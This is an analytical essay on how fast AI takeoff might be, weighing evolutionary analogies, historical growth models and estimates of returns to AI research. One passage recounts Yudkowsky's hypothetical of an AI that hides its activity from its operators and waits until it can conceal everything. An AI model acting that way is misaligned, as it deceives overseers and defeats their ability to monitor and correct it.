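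*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* also objects that natural selection can only make small changes from one generation to the next. If ability nevertheless rose quickly, some small changes must have had large effects. Engineers can make much bigger changes, so they could achieve the same gains faster. The essay counts this as weak evidence for sudden progress in AI.

That evidence is weak because we don't know when selection for intelligence began. If it began late, a quick rise after a long flat stretch reflects the late start and is little evidence of steep slopes. Gingerich's series offers some support for this reading. Brains had about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations, to grow between the start of the first burst and the end of the second. Humans emerged gradually on that timescale, though suddenly compared with the whole history of animal life.

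### How a new process takes over

Christiano has another argument for a gradual start, which doesn't depend on what natural selection favoured. A new source of improvement takes over from an old one when the two are equally fast, because if the new one had been much faster, it would have taken over earlier. So when AI systems take over AI research from people, they should at first improve AI at about the pace people did. Christiano believes culture overtook genes in this way, but Yudkowsky disputes this.

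A simple equation shows how this works. Let x be capability and t be time in millions of years:

dx/dt = 1 + 2^(2(x − 10)).

The 1 stands for the old process, biological evolution, which adds one unit of capability every million years. The second term stands for the new process, culture, which becomes four times as fast with each unit of capability. When x is 0, culture contributes about a millionth as much as genes. When x is 10, they contribute equally. After that culture dominates, and capability heads for infinity at a finite date. The time left until that date, in millions of years, is

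½ × log₂(1 + 2^(−2(x − 10))).

| Capability | Pace of the old process | Pace of the new process | Time until the runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.001 | 5 million years |
| 8 | 1 | 0.06 | 2 million years |
| 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 million years |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 years |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 161,000 years |
| 12 | 1 | 16 | 44,000 years |
| 15 | 1 | 1,024 | 700 years |

At the crossover, the runaway takes half a million years, or 20,000 human generations, though it looks nearly vertical on a chart of the whole 10 million years. Culture had already reached 1% of the old pace about 2.8 million years before the crossover, so anyone keeping records would have had plenty of warning.

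In the early archaeological record, stone handaxes of one general type remained in use for more than a million years, with only modest refinements. Culture apparently changed about as slowly as biology at first, and sped up much later. But stone tools are a poor measure of what people knew, because words and wooden objects from that period have almost all disappeared.

If the same equation ran in years instead of millions of years, the runaway would take six months from when AI systems contributed as much as human researchers. Christiano's estimates for the start of the runaway were similar. He expected people to double the efficiency of AI roughly once a year, and progress to be about twice as fast once AI systems did most of the work. The first doubling would then take about six months, and later ones less. How much less depends on how much each advance in AI speeds up further AI research,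 which researchers have tried to measure directly.

The half-million-year figure comes from the 2 in the exponent. If we replace that 2 with c, the second term becomes 2^(c(x − 10)), and the time from crossover to runaway is 1/c million years. With c at 20, it is 50,000 years. With c at 2,000, it is 500 years, and the warning time also shrinks, from 2.8 million years to about 2,800. The two processes are equally fast at the crossover in each case, as Christiano says, so his argument establishes how fast a takeoff starts but not how long it lasts. He needs another reason to think that the new process speeds up gradually, and the selection argument is his main candidate.

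At very large values of c, the equation reduces to Yudkowsky's picture. One reader of the debate compared that picture to a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push the locomotive at perhaps 1 kilometre an hour, but once somebody fits the part, it accelerates to 100. It never runs by itself at 20% of full power, so nobody can predict its eventual speed from how fast people push it. Similarly, an AI that lacks one essential component might contribute nothing to its own improvement until it has that component, and then improve itself much faster than people could.

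Actual steam engines developed much more slowly. The first ones, around 1700, could only pump water and wasted most of their fuel. Engineers took about a century to build one that could pull itself along rails. Even a poor steam engine was worth improving, and each version paid for the next.

Yudkowsky preferred the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists assembled in Chicago in 1942. Each fission causes k further fissions on average. If k is below 1, a chain that starts with one fission dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − k) fissions, the same formula as for copying a skill. That is 10 fissions when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the chain grows without limit. As Yudkowsky noted, an almost critical pile existed an hour before the critical one, but it produced no useful power.

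The reactor shows that a smooth change in design can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't show that the resulting growth must be fast. The physicists took the reactor only just past the threshold, and its output doubled about every two minutes, slowly enough for them to shut it down by hand. In a bomb, which goes far past the threshold, the doubling takes much less than a millionth of a second. A threshold in AI might likewise lead to slow or fast growth, depending on how far past it the first system is.

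Some obstacles could also hide progress until late. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that regulators and factories account for the rest of the time. An AI that designed it in an hour would barely change when patients received it. He also described an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators, and so would have reason to do nothing unusual until it could hide everything. In both cases, a smooth rise in ability would have uneven effects. These examples are hypothetical, but they weaken any forecast that relies on seeing a large effect on the economy before takeoff.

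### Why culture outran genes

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, concluded that what made cultural evolution so much faster than genetic evolution doesn't exist in AI. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit genes and start again. Humans reduced this loss by passing part of what they learned to the next generation.

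Pope put a rough number on the difference. He assumed that a brain revises what it has learned twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That makes about 1.2 billion revisions per generation, against one round of genetic selection. He then assumed that only one ten-thousandth of this learning enters the lasting stock of culture:

1.2 billion / 10,000 ≈ 120,000.

Pope estimated, after rounding, that culture gathers information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The estimate also assumes that each revision in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which he thought was conservative.

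Pope's least certain figure is the one ten-thousandth of what people learn that survives them, which he had no measurement for. If the share is only a billionth, the advantage almost vanishes. Information flow also differs from visible change. Counted per generation, the artefacts Perreault studied changed only about 35 to 40 times as fast as animals. But Pope's argument depends only on a very large gap between what animals learn and what they hand on, because culture could then suddenly preserve a huge amount of learning that would otherwise be lost.

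AI training has no such gap, according to Pope. Developers don't train millions of small models, delete what each has learned and keep only a slightly better starting design. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model and then keep it. It's true that they usually train the next model from the beginning, which wastes the earlier training. But new models use so much more computing power that the waste is small. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all its predecessors together used only

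1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … ≈ 11%

as much. Reusing all their training perfectly would therefore add about a ninth to the new model's supply, nowhere near a factor of 100,000. If each model uses only three times as much as the last, the gain is 50%.

Pope concluded that human evolution gives no evidence about sudden progress in AI. He thought a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems came to do most of the research that improves them, or if they gathered their own training data, for example by running biological experiments. But he expected both to produce a smaller jump than human culture did, and he thought researchers should assess these possibilities by studying AI.

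Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody understands what happened with culture well enough to rule the analogy out. Animals already had ways of passing on what they learned: many young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind for the next generation. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in certain parts of the brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which could help with imitation. If passing on more knowledge would have brought an enormous advantage, it's strange that animals with these abilities didn't do it long ago.

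Kulveit suggested that something else may have changed first, possibly that culture began to spread by itself. A skill survives only if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other person on average. Suppose everyone who has a skill shows it to two others. If each of them has a 45% chance of learning it, the average is 0.9 and the skill dies out. At 55%, the average is 1.1 and it spreads. Once many skills and ideas spread, people can combine and improve them, which starts a second kind of evolution alongside the genetic one. On this account, culture was a new way of searching for useful ideas, through which people found fire, language and trade.

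He also imagined a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits worked as a magic spell that gave people a large advantage. People there could have been more than able to pass the spell on, yet gained nothing until someone discovered it. If something about language or culture resembled that spell, the leap came from a discovery, and AI developers could make a sudden discovery too.

The fossils can't easily settle which account is right. People have lived with culture for roughly ten thousand generations, and it has changed them. Children's talent for learning from adults may have started this process or evolved because of it. Similarly, a chihuahua's friendliness is little evidence of which wolves people first tamed.

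Some of Kulveit's critics answered that only symbolic language, not imitation or dams, can carry general knowledge about the world. If they are right, Pope's account of a blocked channel that suddenly opened becomes plausible again, but Kulveit's case is also helped, because language could itself be the kind of discovery that arrives abruptly. Pope's reasoning about AI training remains useful even without his conclusion about evolution, because he has shown that one possible cause of a leap, discarding nearly everything each learner has learned, is mostly absent from the way developers train large models.

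Even so, Kulveit doubted that AI was free of such waste. His example was GPT-4, which could follow a new idea that a user explained but didn't know it in the next conversation, whereas a person would usually remember. The two settings that tripled an OpenAI model's score on ARC-AGI-3 give some idea of how much a better memory can add. OpenAI had not retrained the model, so this was a large gain from a small change, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But the gain was on a single benchmark, the model could already play the games, and the settings improved its memory within a game without letting it build up knowledge over the years as a culture does.

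## Does the record of accelerating growth predict a faster next step?

The world economy has sped up at least twice, whereas humans emerged only once. Foragers needed hundreds of thousands of years to double their total output, farmers about a thousand, and industrial societies a couple of decades. If each change in how people live raised the growth rate by a similar factor, the record might show how fast the economy would grow after the next one. Anyone who expects AI to cause that change could then estimate the speed of takeoff without knowing how AI works.

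### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He used 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, going back two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked out early output from early population. Hanson described the series as a succession of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. To join an old mode x to a new mode y, he used the formula

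(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The parameter a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over, with values close to 0 meaning a very gradual change. The best fit gave 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry, so farming replaced hunting quite sharply, while industry has been blending into the older economy for centuries.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the mode before |
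|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson included brains because an economy had to wait for an animal with hands and a large enough brain, but he warned that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. Another speed-up like the two economic ones would give a doubling time of

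6.3 years / 144 ≈ 16 days, or 6.3 years / 246 ≈ 9 days.

An economy that doubles every 16 days grows about 7 million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its usual value. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. Hanson found it hard to see how an economy could grow that fast, but thought earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. In a revised version from December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century.

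On this account, a new mode begins as a small sector that grows at its own pace inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. So something should already be growing at the next mode's pace before the transition. Hanson's candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years, much faster than the economy but far slower than once a fortnight.

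The forecast also depends on a choice between two models that fit almost equally well. Hanson's other model adds four exponential curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It has the same number of adjustable parameters as the model with three modes, and its average error is 1.8%, compared with 1.7%. But its speed-ups are much less regular, and under this model the next doubling time could be anything from about 20 days to four years.

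### What two speed-ups can support

The three-mode model offers only two economic speed-ups to extrapolate from. Suppose that the logarithms of such speed-ups follow a bell curve. With n past values, the standard 95% range for the next one is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is their standard deviation and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For 246 and 144, the mean logarithm is 5.24, s is 0.38 and t is 12.7. The next speed-up could then be anything from about 0.5 to 68,000 times. The economy might double every 12 years, which is slower than the industrial mode, or every 49 minutes.

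Adding the 152 from animal brains narrows the range to 3 to 57 days. Hanson called his estimate "remarkably precise", but nearly all of that precision comes from the animal-brain figure, which measures a different quantity. Even the wide range holds only if another growth mode comes, and two transitions can't establish that one will.

Hanson tested his method by fitting both models only to data up to 1900. The three-mode model gave industry a doubling time of 6.4 years, close to the full-data estimate, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the 20th century, while the four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth and the actual increase was 37-fold. He concluded that timing estimates are less reliable than growth-rate estimates. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted its arrival.

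A history of sudden steps also doesn't imply that the steps will come faster. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, simulated a population that occasionally makes a lucky discovery, which makes a set of related tools worth inventing. Very rarely, a discovery also increases the food supply, so the population grows. In the simulation, the number of tools that people can keep in use rises with the square of the population, so a population 1.5 times as large keeps about 2.25 times as many. This produces long plateaus and sudden bursts without any change in climate or brains. Yet the discoveries that enlarge the population arrive at a constant average rate, because Kolodny and colleagues assumed that a larger population already uses more of its habitat and so finds it harder to increase the food supply. Under another assumption the bursts could accelerate, and the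 archaeological record doesn't show which assumption is right.

### The mathematics of hyperbolic growth

Some researchers replace the separate modes with a single process in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. They use the equation

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b),

where Y is output, and a and b are constants unrelated to the a in Hanson's formula. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, g = a × Y^b. If b is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the doubling time shrinks as Y grows. The time for one doubling is

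Y^(−b) × (1 − 2^(−b)) / (a × b).

Every time Y doubles, this expression shrinks by a factor of 2^(−b). With b at 0.5 the factor is 1/√2, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, all the doublings together take

20 × (1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + …) = 20 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 68 years.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 years | 20 |
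| 2nd | 14 years | 34 |
| 5th | 5 years | 56 |
| 10th | 11 months | 66 |
| 20th | 10 days | 68.2 |

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 68 years, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The time left until then is 1 / (b × g). For an economy growing at 3% a year with b at 0.5, that is about 67 years. If growth stays at 3% instead of rising, the time left stays at 67 years, and the date moves one year later each year.

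Extrapolations of accelerating growth have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population data. On that curve, population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. The hyperbola that best fits Hanson's data on output becomes infinite in 2004, and its average error is 10%, several times that of his growth modes.

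### Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of output

The most careful version is David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roodman noted that most earlier fits did not properly account for chance. A plague or an invention changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so one shock can have effects for centuries. He added random shocks and a term for gradual loss or gain to the hyperbolic equation, using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing financial options.

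His preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. They end in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of thousands of simulated histories. When he ran the simulations forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the model is correct, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

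Standard economics offers a reason for growth to accelerate, which Roodman illustrated with an imaginary economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double everything. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, because everybody can use the same idea at once, so output rises to 4. People can then add four units to each input instead of one. This triples the inputs and raises output ninefold, to 36. In the next generation, output would grow 49-fold.

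Economists usually avoid this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of the economy. Roodman argued that such models produce constant growth only because economists assume it. The criticism is fair when the models are used to explain the past 10,000 years, although growth per person in rich countries has been fairly steady for two centuries.

Roodman did not expect output to become infinite. The model must fail before 2047 because new ideas take time to spread, the Earth receives a limited flow of energy, and people change their behaviour as conditions change. When he extended the model to include natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated economic output rose sharply and then collapsed. In a draft from July 2020, he concluded that the model's good fit points more to an unstable human system than to one destined to keep growing.

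His other tests give more reasons for caution:

- Using different samples of the data moved the median date to between 2041 and 2060.
- When he started the series a million years ago, the model gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off at all.
- Fitted to population alone, it put the median date in 2175.
- Fitted to output per person, it predicted infinite income by 6600 BC.

The last two results matter most, because for most of history almost all growth in output came from population growth. The model describes total output well but fails badly on output per person.

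### How good are the ancient figures?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions a more basic claim, from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that growth sped up in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He agreed that growth increased around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a curve to the population data up to 1700, his range for b was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both steady exponential growth and values nearly as high as Roodman's, so the older data fit either one.

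Christiano, whose views on takeoff had drawn on hyperbolic growth, replied with a simple calculation. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000.

No plausible starting population fits such growth, so growth must have sped up in between. But Christiano conceded that the figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or much more. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is plausible, so growth need not have accelerated. He agreed that this removed one of the main pieces of evidence for a continuous trend.

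Roodman had tested his result by raising or lowering all the early figures, by as much as a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. That suggests the result is robust to errors that all run in one direction, but it doesn't show what would happen if only the figure for AD 1 were badly wrong.

Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about which pattern to expect before looking at the data. Garfinkel thought that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that each probably had its own limit on growth. Foragers who move around can't accumulate much property, for example, and farming societies had to get nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless they all appeared together. Garfinkel thought they roughly did, citing the historian Robert Allen's account,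 in which expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them affordable to run.

Roodman made two further replies in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, as Kremer found, when any b above 0 makes the curve reach infinity. He also argued that growth in separate steps can lead to a runaway. If each of Hanson's modes lasted nine doublings and was 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode with a 16-day doubling time would end after about five months and the next within a day. *A note on historical economic growth* likewise points out that a faster mode remains possible if modes replace the smooth curve.

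Garfinkel's criticism therefore weakens forecasts of a date for the next acceleration and removes a reason to expect one soon, but it gives no reason to rule one out.

### Seventy years without acceleration

The recent data are much better, and they fit a continuing acceleration poorly. World output has doubled nearly four times since 1950. With b at 0.5, the fourth doubling should take about a third as long as the first. The first took about 15 years, so the latest should have taken about five, but the doubling from 2000 to 2019 took 19.

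Seventy years can count against a 12,000-year trend because the equation links growth to the size of the economy, so doublings matter more than years. Output has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BC, and about a quarter of those doublings came after 1950.

Roodman's own checks found the same mismatch. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, and output since 1990 has been unusually low compared with the forecasts. With data only up to 2000, the model's median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding the data up to 2019 made that date 16 years later, 2047.

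The gap has widened since then. The smooth curve Roodman drew through his data shows world output passing $500 trillion in 2037, which implies roughly $140 trillion at the start of 2027. World growth has averaged about 3% a year since 2019, which would bring output to only about $90 trillion by then.

Hanson's model also predicted faster growth than occurred. Its farming and industrial parts are equal in 2020, so output should grow that year at the average of their two rates, about 5.7%. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. De Long's figures include a generous allowance for improvements in the quality of goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year, which explains less than half of the difference.

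A likely explanation for the slowdown is that growing wealth stopped producing more people. For most of history, a larger economy fed a larger population, which had more ideas and made the economy larger still. In the 20th century, richer families began to have fewer children, which weakened the effect of wealth on population. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, named after the year in which it dates the break, shows that the economy's doubling time had until then fallen along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century. Roodman thought it impossible to know whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention. Christiano still regarded renewed acceleration as the most likely outcome, but he summed up the historical case for a takeoff soon as "maybe, maybe not".

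The predicted date of infinite growth depends on which period's data are used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that data from AD 0 to 500 predict infinite growth between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 predict it around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 predict it in the later 20th century.

### Milestones on a straight line

Ray Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" covers a much longer period than any economic series. It plots milestones from the history of life and technology, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards zero near the present. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar plot of the number of "phase transitions" per year. *The 21st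 Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) compared the two series and treated Panov's transitions and Kurzweil's "paradigm shifts" as the same thing.

A straight line of this kind can appear without any acceleration. Suppose one notable event has happened every year for the past billion years. A historian can't list them all, so she keeps one from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million years ago, and so on.

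| Listed event | Gap to the next listed event | Events she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 900 million years | about 900 million |
| 1 million years ago | 900,000 years | about 900,000 |
| 1,000 years ago | 900 years | about 900 |
| 100 years ago | 90 years | about 90 |

The gap is always 90% of the event's age, so

log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9),

which is a straight line. The gaps shrink to nothing at the present day because she measures every age from the present day. If she had made her list in 1500 in the same way, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1500.

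The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) makes this argument about the data behind Kurzweil's chart. It also cites an earlier calculation that attributes the recent speed-up to population, at a rate of two breakthroughs per century for every billion people. At that rate, a world of 250 million people would have one breakthrough every two centuries and a world of 8 billion would have one about every six years, even if people had become no more inventive. In *Postscript Re* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked whether such trends merely connect an arbitrary selection of dots. Veneer Magazine went too far, though, in claiming that any graph with two logarithmic axes shows a singularity at the present, because if the historian had listed every event, all the gaps would be one year and the line would be flat.

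Real acceleration would produce the same slope as the compiler's way of choosing what to include, so we can't tell from the chart which is responsible. Perreault also found that the measured rate of change in artefacts depends on the length of the interval, which adds to the doubt.

The milestones came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's critics. According to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined twelve published or expert lists with one of his own. Each date is generally an average for several events that happened close together. Combining lists can remove one author's quirks but not a habit that all thirteen share, and every author was looking back from about the same time.

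In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accused Kurzweil of failing to define his terms precisely, check his data carefully or estimate uncertainty. Modis thought that change follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, and his fit put the fastest change at around 1990. Modis (2012) added that if the exponential pattern held, 2025 would contain more milestones than the whole of the 20th century, and he thought such events were already overdue when he wrote. AI improved rapidly in 2025, but the year did not bring more turning points than the 20th century, which produced antibiotics, nuclear power and the discovery of DNA's structure. However, Modis fitted his S-curve to the same selected milestones, so his 1990 peak is no more trustworthy than Kurzweil's singularity.

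Korotayev accepted that a simple formula describes the milestones surprisingly well, but he rejected the forecast. He interpreted the date at which the formula breaks down as the point where change begins to slow.

In a reply printed in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that extending a graph with two logarithmic axes isn't valid. He instead based his forecast on exponential trends in particular technologies, measured on an ordinary time scale, after checking how far they could continue within physical limits. An exponential trend never reaches infinity at a finite date, so his forecast depends on what machines could do at a given level of computing power.

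### Is output a measure of intelligence?

Between 10,000 BC and 2019, world output grew about 46,000-fold, while human brains stayed about the same size or shrank slightly. Growth became about 35,000 times faster between Hanson's hunting and industrial modes, without a new kind of mind. Economic history therefore contains no example of what happens to growth when intelligence itself increases.

This can support opposite conclusions. Perhaps intelligence matters less than population, trade and accumulated knowledge, and cleverer machines would change growth only modestly. Or perhaps greater intelligence would add to everything that has sped up growth before, and the record understates what could follow. Output is useful as a measure because it reflects what people achieve together, such as building a power station, which no one could do alone. But it can miss large changes in ability, since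 a machine could surpass every living mathematician and still add very little to the world's income for years.

The strongest link between the growth record and AI is a loop that seems to have operated in the past, in which more output supported more people, whose ideas raised output further. That loop has broken, but if machines could do the work of researchers, a richer economy could build more machines, and more output would again mean more ideas. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, which it defines as more than 30% a year, includes this among its arguments. It also acknowledges that income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The long record makes the loop plausible, but it doesn't show how well or how soon machines would restore it.

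*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects recent scenarios for AI's effect on the economy, with annual figures from 0.12% to 30% or more. Even at 30% a year, the economy would take 2.6 years to double, about 60 times as long as in the slower of Hanson's two estimates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites both Hanson and the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of acceleration in economic data and concluded that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away.

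*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its case for rapid change on the supply of research rather than on past growth. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, AI would account for most of the growth, and a century of technological progress might take less than ten years. That would be a speed-up of somewhat more than 10 times, compared with Hanson's 144 to 246 times. It depends on whether AI can replace human researchers and how much more progress the extra research would produce.

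## Can takeoff speed be worked out from how AI progress feeds on itself?

Researchers can study how much progress extra research produces without extrapolating from the history of farming or the evolution of apes. They trace how better AI speeds up AI research, use recent data to estimate how strong each effect is, and calculate whether progress should speed up, hold steady or slow down. This method uses information that Hanson's growth modes leave out, but its results depend on quantities that AI companies mostly keep private.

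The statistician I. J. Good made the argument behind this approach in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

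Good's premises don't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose that each machine designs a successor that works 10% faster, but that each new design takes twice as much work as the last. Every generation then takes about 1.8 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes more than 200 years. Each machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but progress still slows almost to a halt. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats self-improvement as reinvestment, like savings that earn interest. A mind uses its ability to improve minds, and the growth rate depends on how much ability it gains in return.

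### The returns parameter

The usual measure of that return is r, the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability here usually means software efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to reach the same performance. Ho and Whitfill (2025) give two simple examples in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

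Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their output per day is proportional to their capability. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, but the systems doing the research are twice as productive. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is 2, the work grows by 41% from one doubling to the next while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 71% as long. When r is 1, the two effects cancel. When r is 0.5, the work quadruples and each doubling takes twice as long.

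The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which was roughly Christiano's estimate for the moment when AI systems take over most of the work.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 20 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years | no limit |
| 0.8 | 119% | 12 years | no limit |
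| 0.5 | 200% | 512 years | no limit |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings would take about 3.4 times as long as the first. This is hyperbolic growth again, with the exponent b equal to 1 − 1/r. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so no real system could complete the series. The last column therefore only shows how soon progress would run into some limit.

However, takeoff can be slow even if r is above 1, and fast even if it is below 1. If r is 1.05 and the first doubling takes a year, the runaway takes about 31 years. If r is 0.8 but the first doubling takes only a month, because AI systems suddenly supply an enormous amount of research, software efficiency doubles ten times in about two years. That is an increase of about 1,000 times, even though progress slows throughout the period.

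A thousandfold gain in efficiency isn't a thousandfold gain in intelligence, either. One way to convert between them uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points to the index. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would therefore add about 45 points. That is nearly three times the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows how many points lie between parity and intelligence far beyond human, so we can't calculate a transition time from r.

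### What the estimates of r are worth

While people do most of the research and progress is fairly steady, r is approximately the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The same method works for other technologies, such as computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, while chip density doubled more than 20 times over the same period, so r was about 5.

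Faster chips never set off an explosion in chip progress because they could not do chip research. People had to do it, and companies had to keep hiring more of them as the research got harder. Rising difficulty prevents runaway progress when the researchers are people, but if AI can do AI research, the outcome depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The fact that research keeps getting harder is therefore weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems.

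Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of yearly progress in AI software. They assume that research effort has tripled each year, based on the growth of staff and computing power at the leading companies. The last column of the table applies that assumption to every estimate.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | initial training of small models | 0.4 |
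| 2.5 times | initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | all stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | all stages of development | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, where the difference matters most. Research effort is uncertain too. If it had only doubled each year, the middle row would give an r of 1.6 instead of 1.0. Estimates of staff growth alone range from doubling to tripling each year, and staff counts include many employees who do no research.

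Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, also uses a wide range. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden took r to be between 0.4 and 3.6. They put a 60% chance on the explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance on it compressing more than ten years into less than one. These percentages come from a simulation that combines their judgments about uncertain inputs, so they aren't precise measurements. Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree so much about an explosion because the existing studies rely on flawed data and models.

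### Computing power and the work left over

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the calculation with r assumes that research can speed up with smarter or more numerous researchers alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. If AI systems suggest 100 times as many experiments but the company can run only twice as many, most will wait in a queue.

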